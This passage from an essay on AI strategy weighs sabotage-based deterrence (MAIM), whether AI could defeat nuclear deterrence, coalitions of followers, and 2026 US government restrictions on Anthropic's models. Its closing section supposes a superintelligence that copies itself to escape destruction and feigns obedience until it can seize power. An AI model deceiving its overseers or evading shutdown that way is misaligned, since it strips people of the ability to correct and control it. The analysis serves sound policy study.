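A state must also believe that its rivals would carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and no single step obviously justifies an attack. They also doubt that China would dare to attack. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of being dominated later to the risk of nuclear war now.

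Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. Nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, even though the United States has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. Their point about vagueness is reasonable, but attacks on the grid are easier to deter because a rival gains little from them in peacetime, whereas a state that gave up on superintelligence might think it was giving up control of the world.

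Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its project for fear of sabotage loses the project, which is all that sabotage would have taken from it. Suppose rivals have an 80% chance of stopping a project that would be worth 100 if it succeeded. Continuing is worth 20 on average, and stopping is worth nothing. The threat deters the state only if failure would also do it more than 25 in harm, for example by wasting a great deal of money or risking a war, because an 80% chance of losing 25 cancels out the average gain of 20.

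Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might continue, but say that sabotage would still be useful. The state's refusal to negotiate would confirm its intentions, and having to spend money on protection would slow it down. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage secretly, only the threat of missile attacks would be left to deter them.

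*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple equation to show why nuclear deterrence may not carry over to an AI race. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys all of the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of attacking. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

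Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, the prize must be at least about 122 to justify it. If the chance is 10%, the prize must be at least 9,100. Peace is more attractive when weapons can survive an attack and when retaliation would do more damage.

In the model's AI race, by contrast, the winner dominates the loser so completely that it need not fear retaliation. A catastrophe from uncontrolled AI would hit both sides whoever caused it, so a state does not make itself safer by waiting. Greater danger therefore gives neither side a reason to stop. But this conclusion assumes the loser can do nothing. If the loser could sabotage the project before it was finished, or if its nuclear weapons still worked afterward, the leader would again have something to lose.

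Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these criticisms are really about the race to build superintelligence, which would be tense whether or not anyone adopted their proposals. They recommend that states discuss which activities would provoke them and allow inspections, so that any sabotage is less likely to start a war. This is a good defense of MAIM as advice, but the case that rivals would actually stop a leader is weaker. They would have the motive and probably some of the means, but they might notice too late or lose their nerve.

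### Whether AI could defeat nuclear weapons

A country that fails to stop a rival from building superior AI may still have nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give up anything it considers vital, because Russia could threaten nuclear escalation. So even the hundredfold income gap in RAND's simulations would not by itself let the leader dictate to a nuclear power.

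A leader might be able to overpower nuclear-armed rivals if AI made their weapons useless. Nikita Lalwani describes three ways this could happen. The leader could find and destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build defenses good enough to stop the missiles that survived an attack.

Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are huge and noisy, and the submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker would need to destroy every submarine. If a rival had ten at sea and the attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten would be only about 60%.

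Missile launchers that travel by road are more vulnerable. The United States probably already collects more satellite images than its analysts can examine, and AI could search them for launchers. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, netting over roads and faster vehicles. An attack on the command networks may be the most plausible route, but nobody could test it on the real target beforehand, so a president would have to risk the country on an AI's prediction that it would work.

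The greatest danger may be a temporary period when a first strike looks feasible, which could happen if AI improves faster than rivals can adapt their forces. A rival would see missile defenses or a vast network of ocean sensors being built and have time to respond, but it might not notice that a computer had become much better at analyzing data the leader already had. Even after a sudden breakthrough, though, Winter-Levy expects armed forces to need time for tests and new procedures.

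These are strong reasons to doubt that a modest lead in AI would cancel nuclear deterrence. They are weaker for AI far beyond human level, which Winter-Levy concedes might invent methods nobody can foresee. Nuclear weapons also protect only the countries that have them or have an ally willing to use them.

### Followers that combine

Followers too weak to stop a leader alone might succeed together. They could pool their chips and researchers and stop the leader from using their discoveries. Kokotajlo considered this objection in 2019 and thought such a coalition would be harder to organize than an embargo, because AI research depends more on a few gifted people talking face to face.

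A coalition may also fail because each member would rather let the others contribute. Suppose stopping the leader is worth 50 units to each of ten countries, and nine of them must contribute 10 units each to do it. Every country gains if the leader is stopped, but the one that stays out gains 50 while the others gain only 40. If two or more stay out, nobody stops the leader. The leader can make this more likely by offering a few countries access to its AI in return for staying out.

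Open-weight models give followers some of the benefits of a coalition without any agreement, because each can build on what the others release. When the United States restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published one it had built on a model from China's Alibaba, according to Lawfare. Such releases help followers catch up with what the leader sells, but they don't give followers a plan for stopping the leader.

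Even if a coalition overtook the leader, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage itself, because, as Kokotajlo pointed out, a successful coalition is "just another project". He wondered whether the same was true of today's world economy, but thought the comparison was poor. Almost everyone takes part in the economy, while a few people would control even a broad coalition's AI.

Kokotajlo now favors a deal that includes the leader. In an August 2026 Lawfare podcast, he described a plan in which the United States and China would carry out all new AI research in data centers open to foreign inspectors and publish the results. Companies in several countries could then catch up. Because the data centers built under the deal would make any renewed race much faster, each government could destroy them remotely. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could build its data centers in Mongolia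 and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

The plan would reduce the risk that one country or company dominates, but it depends on the leader voluntarily giving up its lead. Kokotajlo estimated an 18% chance that governments would adopt the plan.

### What governments have done so far

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls hold back a follower, so they protect the leading country's lead rather than limit it.

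It is hard to tell how well the controls work. Chinese developers have far less computing power than the American leaders, but American companies also have more money, so the controls can't explain the whole gap. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average, with help from rented and smuggled chips. This is roughly what one would expect if the controls did more to preserve a lead in hardware than in model quality.

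In June 2026 the US government acted much more directly against one of its own leading companies. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer that evening. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

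The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was necessary. An unnamed White House official said the government had acted only after "begging them for hours to work with us", according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic said that other available models could already do the same things. Test results give Anthropic's claim some support. In a simulated multi-step cyberattack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and an early version of Mythos in three, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

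Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely after officials agreed in July. A June 2 executive order had said that nothing in the relevant section authorized compulsory licenses for AI models, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now face them in practice. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government still had not published its rules, so outsiders did not know which models they covered.

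The episode shows that a government can take a leading company's best product off the market within hours, at least when the company obeys. Antitrust law is far slower. The United States sued Alcoa in 1937 and was still in court over how to restore competition in 1950. Antitrust law can also hinder a coalition, since it limits what competing companies may agree to.

But the order stopped Anthropic from serving customers, not from doing research. It reportedly barred foreigners from using the models, so American employees could presumably have kept using them. A company that kept its best AI to itself would lose even less from such an order, since it would have no customers to cut off. The restrictions might also let others catch up with the leader. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that they could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors.

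Congress could give the government clearer powers. The Center for American Progress mentions two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary and open to challenge in court. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

### When the government supports the leader

A government that can restrain its leading company can also help it. Kokotajlo describes one option in which the United States could slow its own AI companies by a few months but protect their lead by slowing China more, through strict export controls, cyber sabotage or even military strikes.

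The government could also promise massive retaliation for any attack on American AI projects, and move them into fortified data centers. Wildeford and Delaney say this would be risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without agreed limits. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, partly because they expect rivals to try to stop it. If they are right, state support strengthens a leader but also gives rivals more reason to try to stop it.

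State support would also weaken the protection that competition between companies seems to offer. OpenAI and Anthropic may keep each other in check, but both are American. Kokotajlo calls several leading companies in one country "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalize them all.

The company could instead influence the government. Kokotajlo thinks the head of a company with an army of obedient superintelligences might be able to "puppet the United States government". That would give them the power of a state without having to fight one. Nothing so far comes close to this. In 2026 the Defense Department wanted to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and was in a legal fight with the company, and OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for the department's classified systems.

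Such disputes show that a government can help choose which company leads. The Center for American Progress imagines a president approving one company's new model while blocking a competitor's, perhaps because the president's family has invested in the first company. It gives no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to notice it under unpublished rules.

### If the leader is an AI acting for itself

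Other states might find it easier to unite against an AI that its owners no longer controlled. As Hendrycks and Khoja note, losing control of superintelligence would threaten even the developer's allies. The government of the country where the AI was running would also want to stop it, so other states would not have to attack that country to reach the data center.

Deterrence, however, would be much less reliable. Threats work on governments because governments have cities, citizens and their own power to lose. An AI might care about none of these. Destroying a data center might not harm it much if it had copied itself elsewhere, and an attack by many scattered AIs might leave no clear target for retaliation. Likewise, the order that made Anthropic withdraw its models worked because people at the company obeyed it.

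People would also have to know they had lost control. Kokotajlo expects a misaligned superintelligence to pretend to be obedient until it has enough power to stop pretending. If it pretended well, its government might keep protecting it from foreign sabotage, thinking this protected the government's own lead.
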